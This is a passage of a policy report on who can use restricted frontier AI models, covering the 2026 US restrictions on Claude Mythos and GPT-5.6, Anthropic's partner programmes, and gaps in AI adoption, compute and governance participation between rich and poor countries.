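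Alongside this settlement, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to important new models, a share of its compute for testing, and prompt warning of serious bypasses. It also proposed a common scale for judging how bad a bypass is, based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might have prevented the June shutdown, since the Amazon bypass would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were sound. But the scale measures only danger, and an official deciding whether to cut off access worldwide would also need to know who would be affected and what they were using the model for.

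### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day the government partly relented on Mythos. At the government's request, OpenAI released it only to what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web (2026) counted about 20 partners and reported that officials had approved each one, which it called a first for an American frontier model.

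Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds milder than seeking approval. Some observers thought the administration had forced OpenAI to comply. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", but it accepted the limits because it thought they were the quickest route to a general release. The government later removed them.

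OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, but the complaint still has merit. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Within four weeks two companies had restricted their best models, one on the government's order and the other at its request. Foreign customers could not have predicted either restriction from the framework.

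### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November but restricts access to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. Organisations that want to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In October the company split its cybersecurity programme into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access. Applicants need a paid account, according to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

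For most purposes, the public loses very little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference is large only in hacking and some biology, where the safeguards intervene. In June, therefore, access to Fable mattered most for a clinic or a school, while access to Mythos mattered most for a bank's security team.

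Price has become less of an obstacle for those teams. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for partners who had used up their free credits. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Suppose a lender's software takes 50 million tokens to read and the model writes 5 million tokens of findings and fixes. That would have cost $1,875 at the April price and costs $600 now. Many small lenders could afford that, but they are less likely to have an engineer who can judge the findings, or to have the paperwork to pass a security check designed for larger firms.

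Some cybersecurity help goes to organisations with few resources. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund in August for securing open-source software, which people in every country use (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It has also offered up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States close funding gaps, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A county hospital in Texas may therefore find it easier to get help than Malawi's health ministry.

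### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the software of any of the June partners could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This was not a formal entry requirement, but it shows what the company was looking for, and a lender with 40,000 customers would fall far below that scale.

FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for people who provide banking to the poor, expresses concern that the protection might not reach microfinance institutions, mobile money operators and community banks. Mythos's first partners were mostly large American technology companies and big financial institutions. The guide cites a July 2024 attack on a single technology company that served hundreds of small banks in rural India. Nearly 300 institutions lost their payment systems, and their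 customers couldn't withdraw cash or pay digitally, though nobody reported financial losses.

Those tiny banks all shared a larger supplier. A rule that selects organisations by size can protect small lenders if it covers their suppliers, and Anthropic said that many of its new partners were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on. One of them may well supply rural banks, but the banks can't find out because Anthropic hasn't published the list.

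Even for suppliers, though, size is only part of what matters. In an invented example, two companies are candidates for the last place in the programme. A payment company in a rich country has 120 million customers and 400 security engineers, who have missed one of the ten serious flaws in its software. A supplier to rural lenders has 9 million customers and two security engineers, who have missed eight out of ten. Each missed flaw carries a 2% chance of a successful attack in a given year, and the model would find them all.

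Giving the place to the payment company spares an average of 2.4 million people a year from an attack (2% of 120 million). Giving it to the rural supplier spares 1.44 million (16% of 9 million). Choosing the larger company still protects more people, but the gap is much smaller than its size suggests, because it could do most of the work without help. The place should go to the supplier if a frozen account hurts a rural customer more than about 1.7 times as much as it hurts a customer of the payment company. That difference in harm seems quite likely, because the payment company's customer can probably use another card for a week, while a day labourer who can't get at her wages may go without food.

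Anthropic's approach was reasonable for the first weeks, when the company had few places and little time to compare applicants, but it becomes harder to justify as the programme grows.

### Counting countries and counting people

"More than 15 countries" sounds like a small part of the world. Whether it is depends on what one counts.

The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* that the June expansion took Mythos beyond the United States and Britain. Anthropic refused to name the countries, but IDM, an Australian trade publication, repeats the newspaper's list of 14 new ones: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States and Britain bring the total to 16. The United Nations has 193 members, and the world had about 8.2 billion people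 in 2025. The figures below use rounded UN population estimates for that year.

| Countries counted | Number | Share of UN members | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 2 | 1% | 420 million | 5% |
| Adding the 13 rich countries on the list | 15 | 8% | 970 million | 12% |
| Adding India | 16 | 8% | 2.4 billion | 30% |
| Adding the rest of the EU | 36 | 19% | 2.6 billion | 31% |

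Adding India alone raises the share of population from 12% to 30% but hardly changes the share of countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also among the new partners. The last row counts ENISA as reaching all 27 member states, which more than doubles the number of countries but adds only about 150 million people. A company could therefore choose whichever count made it look more inclusive.

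The list is probably missing a country or two. Adding Indonesia would raise the population share by more than three percentage points, but adding Singapore would barely change it.

Counting countries is the better way to gauge how many governments have a protected bank or power company at home, and so some local experience to draw on. Population is the better guide to how many people could benefit, although 30% greatly overstates what is known. India's share of the programme might be one telecoms company, and a villager in Bihar gains nothing from that if she banks with a cooperative that runs other software. Neither count shows that the list includes no African or Latin American country, or that India is the only country on it that is not rich.

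### Head starts, shared fixes and short delays

Critics of tiered access argue that it means fewer people benefit from AI. They say that advanced models are very useful, that the people who lose access are mostly those who already have the least, and that nothing compensates them for the loss. Defenders have several replies.

Their best reply in the case of Mythos is that defenders needed a head start. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, but fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without strong safeguards, criminals could have attacked hospitals that had no time to prepare. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and said that some might release them without safeguards. The first partners had about nine weeks before a public version with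 safeguards came out, and they found thousands of flaws in that time.

But this is a reason to exclude attackers, and most of the organisations left out were defenders. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those. The number was small partly because Anthropic couldn't have vetted them all by June. That excuse weakens as the months pass, and the October programme, which any security team can apply to join, is a better answer to the critics than Glasswing was.

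People without access to a restricted model also benefit when those with access use it to fix widely used software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. It also found ways to take over a machine running the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers. The maintainers have fixed all of these flaws. A bank in Nairobi gets the Linux fix for free, just as a bank in New York does, without having used the model. For shared software, it matters little who has the model, as long as they are responsible.

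The reply has two gaps. First, a lender's own software, perhaps written by a local firm ten years ago, isn't on any Glasswing partner's list. Second, a fix protects only those who install it. Suppose Linux maintainers publish a fix in March. The bank in New York installs it within days, but a small lender updates its servers only in January and July. Attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw, so for about four months the lender is in more danger than before. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now a greater bottleneck than finding them, which suggests that small lenders need technicians at least as much as a better model.

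Defenders can also point out that the delays in June were short. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and it was back in under three weeks, so little direct harm was done. However, nobody knew on 12 June that the restriction would end on 30 June. A hospital in Dhaka choosing an AI system to sort its X-rays would now have to consider that Washington might switch it off without notice, and could reasonably choose a weaker system instead. The restriction on Mythos has also lasted much longer than the one on Fable, and has now been in place in one form or another for eight months.

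The last reply to critics of tiered access is that wider access means more misuse. This is true of any dangerous capability, and critics rarely deny it, but they can answer that nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The June order barred a Canadian engineer at Google's offices in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but allowed an American fraudster in the same town. A developer can sort users better by blocking dangerous tasks for everyone, as Fable's safeguards do, and lifting the blocks for organisations that pass a check, whatever their nationality.

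Blocking tasks has drawbacks too. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An honest programmer in Lagos and one in London are equally affected, at least if both can apply to have the blocks lifted, so this seems much fairer than cutting one of them off.

As with the wheat-breeding model, weaker enforcement abroad can justify stricter checks on some foreign users, but it is no reason to treat a Swedish power company or a Kenyan bank as more likely to commit crimes than its American counterpart.

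Taken together, the replies justify the early restrictions on Mythos fairly well and the nationality rule hardly at all.

### When exclusion would matter most

Being shut out of the best model hurts only if the next best is much worse. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) define the "frontier premium" as the difference in usefulness between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. They wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, to advise middle powers, which have some international influence but no frontier developer to match the American and Chinese ones. They describe four possible worlds, based on the size of the premium and the speed of AI progress.

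In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Companies learn to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government can then restrict the best systems, and has a motive to do so because their military uses go far beyond those of Mythos. The writers expect this world to divide into those who have access to these systems and those who don't. Allied governments might get special access for their agencies, but the public would not. The writers see the restrictions of June 2026 as an early sign of such a regime.

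They call the other worlds Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Tiered Access, the gap is large and progress is slower. Countries on a lower tier would lose a good deal, but they would have years to bargain for a better place. In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap is small. A country could get most of what it needed from open models, and adapting too slowly would be the greater danger. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so a government would gain more from training nurses to use AI than from lobbying for permission to buy the best systems.

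The writers acknowledge that the two variables depend on each other. In early 2026, open models lagged the leading models by four months. If the usefulness of AI doubled every two years, a country that far behind would have 89% of what the leaders had. If it doubled every four months, the country would have half. These rates are illustrative, since nobody can measure usefulness that precisely, but they show that a short lag is reassuring only while progress is slow.

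The premium also varies by task. A model that translates leaflets for a clinic only has to be good enough, and a free one may already be. In cybersecurity, a defender has to keep up with the attackers, so a modest gap can decide who wins. For most civilian uses, the end of 2026 looks more like Transform or Die, with fast progress and capable models a few months behind the leaders. For finding software flaws, it has looked more like Chokepoint World since April. Most comparisons report an average gap across all tasks, which would understate how much exclusion harms a bank or a power company.

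### How shut-out states respond

Winter-Levy and colleagues list what governments are trying. Some want to build their own models, or to pool money to build frontier models and hardware together. Others look for a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that nobody can easily replace. Still others are betting on faster adoption or on new kinds of technology. Many governments have made no serious move.

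The writers favour chokepoints because they are useful in almost every future, especially the worst one. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. If the US government cut off either country, it would risk its own supply. Both countries were on the reported Glasswing list, and Business Today names the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix among the partners. This fits the theory that chokepoints give a country leverage but doesn't prove it, since both countries are also American allies with a lot of software to protect.

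Leverage takes a long time to build. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and few countries have the money for a similar investment or can wait four decades for results. A national model may not help much either if it runs on imported chips, because BIS can decide how many the country gets. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports even to Switzerland.

Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Bangladesh makes no part of an AI chip, and threatening to withhold its business would not worry officials in Washington. It can still limit the disruption from a sudden cut-off. A ministry could write its software so that it can change models within a day, keep a copy of an open model on a local server, and test in advance which services would keep working. These steps would not give the country's banks a better tool for finding flaws, but they would keep a benefits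 office open after an order like the one of 12 June.

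## How the benefits are distributed so far

Most people in poor countries don't use AI services, so they would not lose one if the US government cut off access. Microsoft estimates that about 16% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 29% in the Global North. These figures cover only one kind of benefit. The gap is probably much larger when measured in money, although the South has more users in total.

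### What counts as a benefit

Each way of getting a share of AI's benefits has its own usual measure. Researchers also compare countries by compute, because chips are easier to count than profits. However, having chips in a data centre does not by itself benefit anyone.

| Benefit | Usual measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of adults who have used an AI tool | How much they use it, and whether it helps |
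| Compute | Computing power, by location or owner | Who rents the machines |
| Income and jobs | Labour costs saved, wages, employment | Who keeps the savings, and what would have happened without AI |
| Public services | Clinics, schools or offices that have adopted AI | Whether patients and pupils are better off |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies and data centres | Indirect holdings, such as pensions |

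Counting users gives equal weight to a student who asks a chatbot one question and a programmer who runs agents all day. It also leaves out people who benefit without using a computer, such as a villager whose clinic uses AI to reorder medicines before they run out.

Figures on labour costs can count a worker's loss as a gain. If a publisher replaces a translator with AI, the saving appears as a benefit, but it goes to the publisher or its readers while the translator loses her work. Ownership of the companies that profit from AI is also hard to trace because much of it is indirect. For example, Norwegians own part of Nvidia through their state oil fund, and many American teachers do through their pensions.

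### Use in the Global North and South

Microsoft's reports on AI use cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own platforms and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

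| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between usage rates in the North and South has hardly changed. Microsoft's statement that use grew more than twice as fast in the North in the first quarter compares a rise of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, use grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South that quarter, and about 5% in both in the second quarter. This is less alarming than the headline, but more than four in five working-age people in the South still do not use AI.

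The two averages also don't show how many users live in the South. Combined with the world average of 18.8%, they imply that about 79% of working-age people and more than two-thirds of AI users live in the countries Microsoft classes as the Global South.

Differences within the South are also large. IT-Online puts South Africa at 23.1% in the first quarter, almost twice Thailand's 12.4%. The United Arab Emirates led the world in the second quarter with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). 凤凰网 gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which was the first-quarter figure. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked only 21st, with 33.0%.

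These estimates are least reliable for the poorest countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries where it lacks enough data, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. If the countries with good data are also better connected, the regional average overstates AI use in the others.

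### Claude use by country

Anthropic publishes a narrower measure based on use of its own model, Claude. Its AI Usage Index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. According to Anthropic's India brief, India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, more than any country except the United States. But India has about 18% of the world's people, so its share of use is about a third of its share of the population.

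In Anthropic's 2025 index of Claude use per working-age person, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The gaps between countries are much smaller in Microsoft's figures, which count people rather than conversations.

Income is a strong predictor of the scores. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tended to have a 0.7% higher score. That relationship implies that a country ten times as rich per person would use Claude about five times as much.

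Poorer countries do not seem to be catching up. Anthropic's January 2026 index found no clear change between August and November 2025. The next edition, based on a week in February, reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person had increased their share of use from 45% to 48%, after adjusting for population. Within the United States, by contrast, the top ten states' share fell from 40% to 38%. A single week's sample can't establish a trend, but the difference makes sense because low-use American states already have electricity, fast internet and a language that the models handle well.

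The index covers only one company's product, Claude, and about a third of conversations on its consumer site concern computing or mathematics. A country where people mostly use ChatGPT or a Chinese model would score low even if many people there used AI.

### Computing power

Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than use of AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States has about 4% of the world's working-age people and, based on Microsoft's figures, about 7% of the world's AI users.

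The two numbers are not directly comparable, because American-owned machines also serve users in Lagos and Jakarta. Ownership figures therefore overstate how much computing Americans use, but they are a good guide to who receives the rent, and a better guide than location to who could turn the machines off. A data centre in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's total on a map even if an American company owns it and its customers are in California.

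### One gap, three sizes

An invented example shows how far the choice of measure can change the result. A rich country has 10 million adults, 40% of whom use AI, and a poor country has 50 million, 10% of whom use it. The share of adults who use AI is four times as high in the rich country.

The average user in the rich country makes 60 requests a month. In the poor country the average is 15, because mobile data is expensive and the free version has a daily limit. Averaged over all adults, including non-users, the rich country makes 24 requests a month per person and the poor one 1.5, a sixteenfold difference.

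If each request saves five minutes of work, AI saves two hours a month per adult in the rich country and seven and a half minutes in the poor one. An hour of work costs $30 in the rich country and $2 in the poor one, so the monthly savings are worth $60 and 25 cents per adult, which widens the gap from 16-fold to 240-fold.

The jump from 16 to 240 comes entirely from wages, which were unequal before anyone used AI. As a proportion of what people earn, the gap is still sixteenfold. Money is the right measure of whether AI is widening the wealth gap between the two countries, but a poor measure of how much AI matters to someone. A correct diagnosis is worth as much to a person earning $2 an hour as to one earning $30, yet it would barely change these figures. By number of users, the poor country is ahead, with 5 million against the rich country's 4 million.

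### Who benefits within countries

In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounts for almost all the money that AI saves, according to an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026). They used five rounds of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, to estimate how much AI saves in labour costs in each occupation. Their concentration index, which rises as fewer occupations account for the savings, was close to 1.0 in these economies.

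This finding may partly reflect who uses Claude. Anthropic observes that early users in poorer countries tend to be technical workers or students, and that casual use comes later. A study of free chatbots on phones might find the benefits more widely spread. Even so, the finding is a reason not to judge a country by its total use, since India could rank second in the world while most of the value went to programmers in a few cities.

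Better-paid work also uses more computing power. Anthropic's June 2026 index matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do each task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. This comparison doesn't directly measure users' own pay, since a poorly paid assistant may be drafting a contract, a task lawyers usually do.

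People who start late may also get less from each conversation. According to Anthropic, users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded more often than newer users, by about 4 percentage points after allowing for the task, model, language and country. If people learn by practice, countries that adopt AI early will gain an advantage beyond having more users. But the gap could also arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude and so dropped out of the sample. The success rates also rely on Claude's own judgment of whether each conversation succeeded.

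The evidence on differences between men and women comes from a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026 and linked to respondents' Claude usage. Only 12% of the roughly 9,700 linked respondents were women. Even among people in similar occupations, women delegated whole tasks to Claude less often than men did and spent more time in conversation with it. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but not everyone answered and the researchers excluded infrequent users, so women may well make up more than 12% of Claude's users. The survey also can't establish how far women lag behind men in using AI generally.

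In the survey, workers early in their careers thought AI could do a larger share of their work than experienced workers did, and they were the most worried about losing their jobs. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. People in lower-income countries were also more worried about job losses. The respondents were frequent Claude users, many of them programmers and managers, and only 10% thought their own job was at risk. Microsoft's measure excludes people over 64.

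Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that AI use is lower in countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. On a general knowledge test in Japanese, OpenAI's models improved from 50% in 2023 to 80% in 2024, and the gap with their English scores shrank from 20 points to nine. The share of Japanese people using AI then rose by 34% between early 2025 and early 2026, while the world average rose by 18%. Japan didn't become much richer or better connected in that time, so the models' better Japanese is a plausible cause, although Microsoft points out that new national policies also took effect.

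These figures include almost no information about disability. Microsoft estimates use by country from anonymous device data, which can't reveal whether a user is blind or deaf. Even a separate count of disabled users would be hard to interpret, because it would count people equally however much they benefited. A blind man who uses AI to read his post aloud may benefit more than almost anyone, while another may open a chatbot once, find that his screen reader can't handle it and never return.

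### Jobs

RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It probably affects young people looking for a first office job the most, and they are not included in counts of workers who lost jobs.

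The report names AI as a possible cause, and it is hard to make a stronger claim. The decline began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when chatbots could do little office work unaided. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. AI could have contributed little to the decline in its first year and a great deal in the most recent one, but the total can't show this.

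AI has changed programmers' work more than almost anyone's, yet Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record 2.2 million, and was still growing in March 2026. It attributes the growth to companies ordering more software as it gets cheaper. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has reason to favor this explanation, and it concedes that it is too early to know the full effect. A better test would compare hiring in office jobs that AI can largely do with hiring in similar jobs that it can't, in the same industries and years.

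Even a clear answer for the United States would not cover the effects in other countries. If American firms use AI to answer customers' calls, some of the people they don't hire will be in Manila or Bangalore, and American employment figures will not include them.

### How much of the gap comes from security policy

Security restrictions probably explain little of the gap in everyday use between rich and poor countries. The gap was already 9.8 points in early 2025, more than a year before anyone restricted Mythos or Fable. When the June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut down Fable, users in rich and poor countries alike lost access. Export controls on chips are older, so timing alone can't rule them out, but they don't prevent someone in Nairobi from using a chatbot that runs on chips in another country.

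Microsoft's figures allow a rough calculation. In the first quarter of 2026, use was 1.79 times as high in the North as in the South. About 90.1% of people in the North had internet access and 70.1% had basic digital skills, compared with 65.7% and 48.2% in the South. The gap in use then splits into three factors:

1.79 ≈ 1.37 (internet access) × 1.06 (digital skills among people online) × 1.23 (everything else)

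In proportional terms, internet access accounts for a little over half of the gap and skills for about a tenth. The last factor covers price, language, unreliable electricity, personal preference and all security restrictions. Even if security restrictions explained all of it, which is very unlikely, removing them would raise use in the South only from 15.4% to about 19%.

The calculation has weaknesses. Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates of AI use, so part of the result may come from the method. Richer countries can also afford better networks and schools, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from income and how much from connectivity. And people who lose internet access whenever the power fails may still be counted as having it. Still, these errors would have to be very large for security policy to be the main cause of the gap.

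The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly attributes limited adoption to weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. An American export licence would not fix problems such as unreliable power or a lack of trained hospital managers. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) examines the conditions that help or hinder AI adoption in the Global South, rather than only the technology's capabilities.

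Chip restrictions could still matter indirectly. A university that can't get chips may never train a model in the local language, and people who speak only that language will then have less reason to use AI. Language would appear to be the cause of their low use, although a chip rule was partly responsible. This is plausible for Brazil or Malaysia after November 2026, but less so for most of the poorest countries, which could buy very few chips even without a licence requirement.

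### Countries under chip controls

Chip controls do not seem to have held back everyday use of AI. Iran, Belarus and Russia are under American arms embargoes and face the strictest controls, but Microsoft lists them among the 15 economies where use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026. The share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide.

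This evidence is weaker than it looks. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's data are especially limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Growth is also easier from a low base, and use might have risen faster without the controls. Some people may be using Chinese models, or reaching American ones through foreign connections. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries in the Global South more choice of technology, which should reduce the effect of any one supplier's restrictions.

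The American rule of November 2026 put Singapore and Thailand under the same new licence requirement. A few months earlier, 64.3% of working-age people in Singapore already used AI, compared with 13.4% in Thailand, so the rule can't have caused that difference.

Researchers could estimate the new rule's effect on AI use by comparing future growth in Thailand and Malaysia with growth in a neighbour outside the rule, such as the Philippines. If use rose by three points in Thailand and Malaysia by the end of 2027 and by five in the Philippines, the estimate would be that the rule had reduced growth by two points. This assumes that use would otherwise have grown by the same amount in all three countries.

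That condition is hard to meet. The US government chose these countries because it thought buyers there were likely to pass chips on, and countries with a busy chip trade differ from their neighbours in other ways. Companies may have stocked up before the rule took effect, or may now build in the Philippines instead, which would make the gap look larger than the harm to Thailand. A Thai election or a cheaper phone plan could also obscure an effect of two points.

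Even a perfect comparison of users would miss most of the effects of chip controls. The controls would first affect who builds data centres, who owns them and what local firms pay to rent them. Those changes might take years to reach ordinary users, if they ever did. Comparing countries also can't reveal effects that reach all of them at once, such as a change in the world price of chips or an attack that the controls prevented.

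Security policy explains more of the differences in compute. American export controls have aimed to limit China's supply of AI chips since 2022, and China is one of the few countries that could otherwise afford to buy them on an American scale. Malawi lacks AI chips much more because of money and electricity than because of security policy.

Access to the most restricted models depends almost entirely on policy. In April 2026, an ordinary bank in Ohio or Nairobi could not have bought Claude Mythos Preview, regardless of its money, skill or electricity supply. At first, therefore, the restriction divided a few large institutions from everyone else more than it divided rich countries from poor ones.

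## Giving excluded countries and groups a say

Neither the bank in Ohio nor the bank in Nairobi had any influence over who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked the first partners, and when the US government restricted newer models in June, American officials decided when to lift the restrictions. People who want to open up decisions like these use "participation" to mean anything from getting a copy of the evidence to having a veto.

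### Degrees of participation

Sherry Arnstein, a US official who had worked on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give people in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, people learn about a plan, comment on it and may get a few seats on a committee, but officials still decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people share the decision or make it themselves.

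A shorter version is enough for AI:

| Degree | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what others have found or decided | Governments reading the UN scientific panel's report |
| Being consulted | Comment before a decision | Written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue |
| Voting | Help to decide, and possibly lose | The General Assembly's vote on the panel's members |
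| Holding a veto | Block a decision alone | Permanent members of the UN Security Council |

A higher rung doesn't guarantee more influence. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass by qualified majority. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others had cast exactly 11 in favour, which was impossible, because fours and twos always add up to an even number. On these proposals, Luxembourg had a vote and no say. (It could still argue its case, and many other decisions needed unanimity.)

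A better test is whether participation led decision-makers to do something they would not otherwise have done. The best evidence is a draft published before the consultation, a record of what participants asked for, and a final version with reasons for each rejected request. The test can miss some influence, such as when countries drop a proposal because they expect another country to veto it. A draft may also go unchanged because participants agreed with it. The test is therefore most informative when participants and decision-makers started out wanting different things.

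### The 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent international initiatives, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members and most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

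The figure depends on which initiatives one counts. The advisory body left out the UN's own agreements, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members have adopted. Including that recommendation would have brought the number of countries in no initiative close to zero. Leaving it out is defensible, because governments with frontier developers hold much of their discussion outside the UN, but the advisory body was also arguing for a larger UN role.

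A country can also join an initiative without influencing it. If it signs a finished text, it counts as a participant, even if nobody would have changed the text at its request.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, with 29 governments and a handful of AI companies. Gruver-Barr and LaForge complained that month that most discussion of AI rules took place in countries with a combined 1.3 billion people, while the 6.7 billion in low- and middle-income countries got little attention. The Bletchley summit was somewhat broader, since China, India, Indonesia and Brazil signed its declaration. But Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories, and neither Bangladesh nor Pakistan signed.

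| Summit | Countries that signed the main text | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Nearly all of Africa |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | The United States and Britain, which attended |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | More than half of the UN's members |

The Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired, drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI called for wider access, a smaller digital divide and less concentrated markets, and covered jobs and the environment as well as safety. But 33 of the 58 signatories were European and only seven were African, although the African Union's Commission also signed.

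The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and told other governments not to work with authoritarian regimes on AI. Britain cited the text's gaps on governance and security. The refusal showed how little the other 58 governments could do, because they had agreed on a text about market concentration without the country where most of the leading companies are based.

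A year later India hosted the first summit in the Global South. The United States, Britain and China all signed the New Delhi declaration, which offered only voluntary schemes. Because nothing in it was binding, the United States could sign even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

The summits pass the participation test in one respect, because their agenda widened from catastrophic misuse and loss of control to include access and jobs after more countries joined and India began helping to run the meetings. There is no similar sign that the wider membership changed what any company released or any government restricted. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

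### The UN's scientific panel

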